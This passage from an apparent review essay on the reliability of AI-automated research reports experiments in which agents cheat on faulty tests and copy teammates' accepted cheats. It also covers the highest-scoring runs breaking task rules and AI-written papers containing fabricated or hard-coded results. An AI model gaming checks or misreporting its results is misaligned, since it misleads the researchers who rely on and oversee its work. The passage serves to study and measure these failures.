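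It is also the standard with the least data. PaperBench came close to providing some, but it compared people and agents on only three papers, and it measured how much of the work they completed instead of how often they reached false conclusions. Most of the error checks have covered either people's work or agents' work, but not both. The GPT-5 checker was used on published papers from conferences and a journal, while Lee and colleagues applied their integrity check only to papers by agents.

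A fairly easy first step would be to run the GPT-5 checker on AI-written papers and the integrity check on papers by people. The GPT-5 checker needs only a paper's text. The integrity check needs code and execution logs, so a team would have to ask researchers to keep logs from the start of a project. Papers by people might often fail the integrity check too, since one wrong number is enough to fail it.

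### When agents can see each other's work

An error rate measured on agents working alone may not hold when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check), with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or report the fault.

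When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

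A single example was often enough, as a later experiment with three OpenAI models showed.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

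Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, or that the record may show them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The copying of rejected cheats fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, a laboratory should keep rejected cheats out of the shared record instead of just labelling them, although its agents would then learn less from each other's failures.

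Warnings worked better, but only if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, cheats fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. When a cheat had already passed the tests, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted", but the share of cheats still rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

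The habit lasted longer in a smaller experiment, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, so starting a new conversation for each task removes most of the effect.

The 94% isn't a forecast for ordinary research, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and no honest agent could pass every test. Research agents often face checks they can pass honestly. But the nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study shared their findings and code, and some raised their scores without doing the intended task. A laboratory that runs agents this way should measure the error rate of the whole team, because a fault that is rare in single agents can become common once it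 works for one of them.

### Missing code and logs

Automation should make missing code less of a problem, because an agent has to write code to run an experiment and its software can record every command and result. The language model that Luo and colleagues tested was much better at spotting faults when it had such records as well as the paper.

Full records also let people trace individual numbers. Lee and colleagues released the files from every agent's project, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues used them to build a program that matches each number in a paper to a result file. The program also checks that the surrounding text describes the same experiment, because searching for the number alone would accept 87% to 95% of misplaced numbers. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications (92%). It could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the others were fine too, so failing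 this check is not evidence of an error. The program can't check most papers by people, because their authors don't release the result files.

These gains depend on somebody releasing the records. Ding and colleagues found that most automated research systems come with code, but far fewer come with random seeds or execution records. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 results from 144 AI-written papers against the papers' code, and the agent could not reach a verdict on 29% of them. The share was 2% for FARS, a fully automated system from 2026. It was 69% for the accepted papers at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, and people had also worked on those papers. The difference suggests that missing code depends more on how people set up and publish a project than on whether an AI system did it.

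### Weak comparison methods

Agents make it cheap to retune comparison methods fairly in small experiments, but not yet with large models. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple recommender method. Doing the same for five comparison methods takes 175 runs on each dataset. If a run takes six minutes on an H100, at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, the search costs $35 and needs almost none of a researcher's time. If a run takes 100 hours, the search costs $35,000.

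A researcher can also have an agent tune every method without telling it which one is new. This would remove the usual motive for neglecting the old ones.

Agents show little sign of doing any of this unasked. The agents in ResearchArena tended to use outdated comparison methods, and one in RECLAIM kept building on a version despite having evidence that the version scored too low. Automation will probably leave this problem about the same size until someone makes tuning part of the task.

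### Selective reporting

Of the five failings, selective reporting seems the most likely to get worse with automation. An agent can try hundreds of variants in the time a person needs for a few, and both systems that Luo and colleagues tested picked experiments partly based on test scores.

Picking the best run can also mean picking one that broke the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated the same task many times with several coding agents and found that a disproportionate share of the highest-scoring runs had broken the task's rules. If 10 of 100 runs broke the rules and scored above all the others as a result, the best run would certainly be one of those 10, even though the overall rate of rule-breaking was only 10%.

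Luck also makes the results less reliable. In the same study, the gains were two thirds smaller on data from a later year than on data from the year the agents had tuned on. Reliably detecting the effect of one upgrade to the underlying model would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart when they use the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

Automation also helps here, though, since an agent's logs can show how many variants it tried.

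### Leakage

Agents don't seem to train on test data very often. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues found much of it, although they looked for fewer kinds of data leak than the surveys of human research covered.

The worst leaks in human-run studies were also more subtle. In two of the civil war studies, the leak was already in a data file that the researchers had reused, and an agent that downloaded the same file would inherit it. Neither of these AI studies tested whether agents would notice a leak like this, so the safest guess is that automation won't much change how often it occurs.

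Two other kinds of error could become more common. Agents can quickly overfit to a test set by submitting to it repeatedly. An agent's language model may also have been trained on the test questions or the solution, as the models in RECLAIM may have been.

### Misreported results

Early research systems made misreporting worse. Chen and colleagues found that 21% of the results they checked conflicted with the code or data behind them, or 30% excluding the results they could not settle. They call all of these fabrications, including those caused by programming bugs and wrong formulas. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 cases they reviewed. When the experiment itself didn't match its description, the most common reason (45% of cases) was that the system had replaced part of it with simulated or hard-coded values. AI reviewers missed over 85% of the problems, mostly because they read the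 paper without analysing its code.

Newer systems do better. For FARS, the share of conflicting results was 0.4%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the judgments on the papers from Lee and colleagues' test and found that papers almost never failed the requirements meant to catch overt cheating, such as hard-coded values. Most failures occurred because a paper didn't match the work done. GPT-6 Astra passed the whole check on most of its papers, but most of the other agents never did.

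People misreport their work as well. 程 describes an ICML 2026 paper whose main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, though the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model that appears nowhere in the paper's code. Chen and colleagues tested only AI-written papers, as did Lee and colleagues, so neither study can show whether agents misreport more than people do. Most of the agents tested very likely do, but it is unclear whether the best ones do.

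### Whether agents will repair the record

Some researchers expect agents to clean up published research faster than they pollute it. The largest demonstration so far comes from economics, where the leading journals have long required authors to share code and data. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 sets of such materials from five journals. Earlier studies of this kind had covered dozens or hundreds of papers. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

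The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). It also sped up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy, and proposed extensions of the original analysis in 923. Faster calculations make it practical to test whether a result depends on one arbitrary choice. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

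These numbers probably overstate how much is wrong. A flag is not a confirmed error, and some flags concern only an appendix. An estimate close to zero can also change by more than 100% when the absolute change is very small. Even so, no group of people could have checked this many articles in a reasonable time. In machine learning, the Hugging Face challenge has already led some authors to start correcting their papers.

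The opposing view is that people's attention is the scarce resource, because somebody still has to decide what to trust. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe giving groups of agents a topic and telling them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and proofs that would take the two researchers months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They argue that publishing relies on authors checking their work before reviewers see it, and that this check disappears when one person can produce more than they can read.

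They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This only partly supports their case, because the other 54% spend a quarter or less and keep most of the gain. But their worry applies more strongly to machine learning than to some of their own results, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, and no equivalent check exists for whether a comparison was fair.

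The two sides disagree mainly about whether checking results will get easier as quickly as producing them has. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 300 are faulty, and an AI checker catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 250 results and passes 750, of which 120 (16%) are faulty. If people had produced 100 results with the same 30% error rate and no checker, 30 would be faulty. A result that passes the checker is more likely to be sound than an unchecked one, but there are four times as many faulty results in circulation. Sorting out the flagged results would also take one person about three months, at two hours each. The checker will miss more faulty results if it tends to overlook the same errors as the agents that did the work.

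The cost of checking a paper also depends heavily on how much of it someone wants to confirm. In RECLAIM, where agents looked for one result from the cheapest suitable experiment, each confirmed replication cost $66. Huxiu reports a median cost of about $8,900 for completely reproducing one of the ICML papers that SAI examined, and over $100,000 for 17 of them. At $8,900 each, reproducing all 23,918 papers submitted to that conference would cost more than $200 million.

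The optimists have the better evidence on faults that leave a trace in the files. Researchers who checked the code audit by Iversen and colleagues rejected very few of the findings they assessed. Disputes about what an experiment shows are much harder to settle. Abid reports that teams in the Hugging Face challenge reached conflicting results on many papers. A person has to resolve each conflict, and someone then has to act on the answer, because machine learning conferences still don't attach a failed replication to the original paper.
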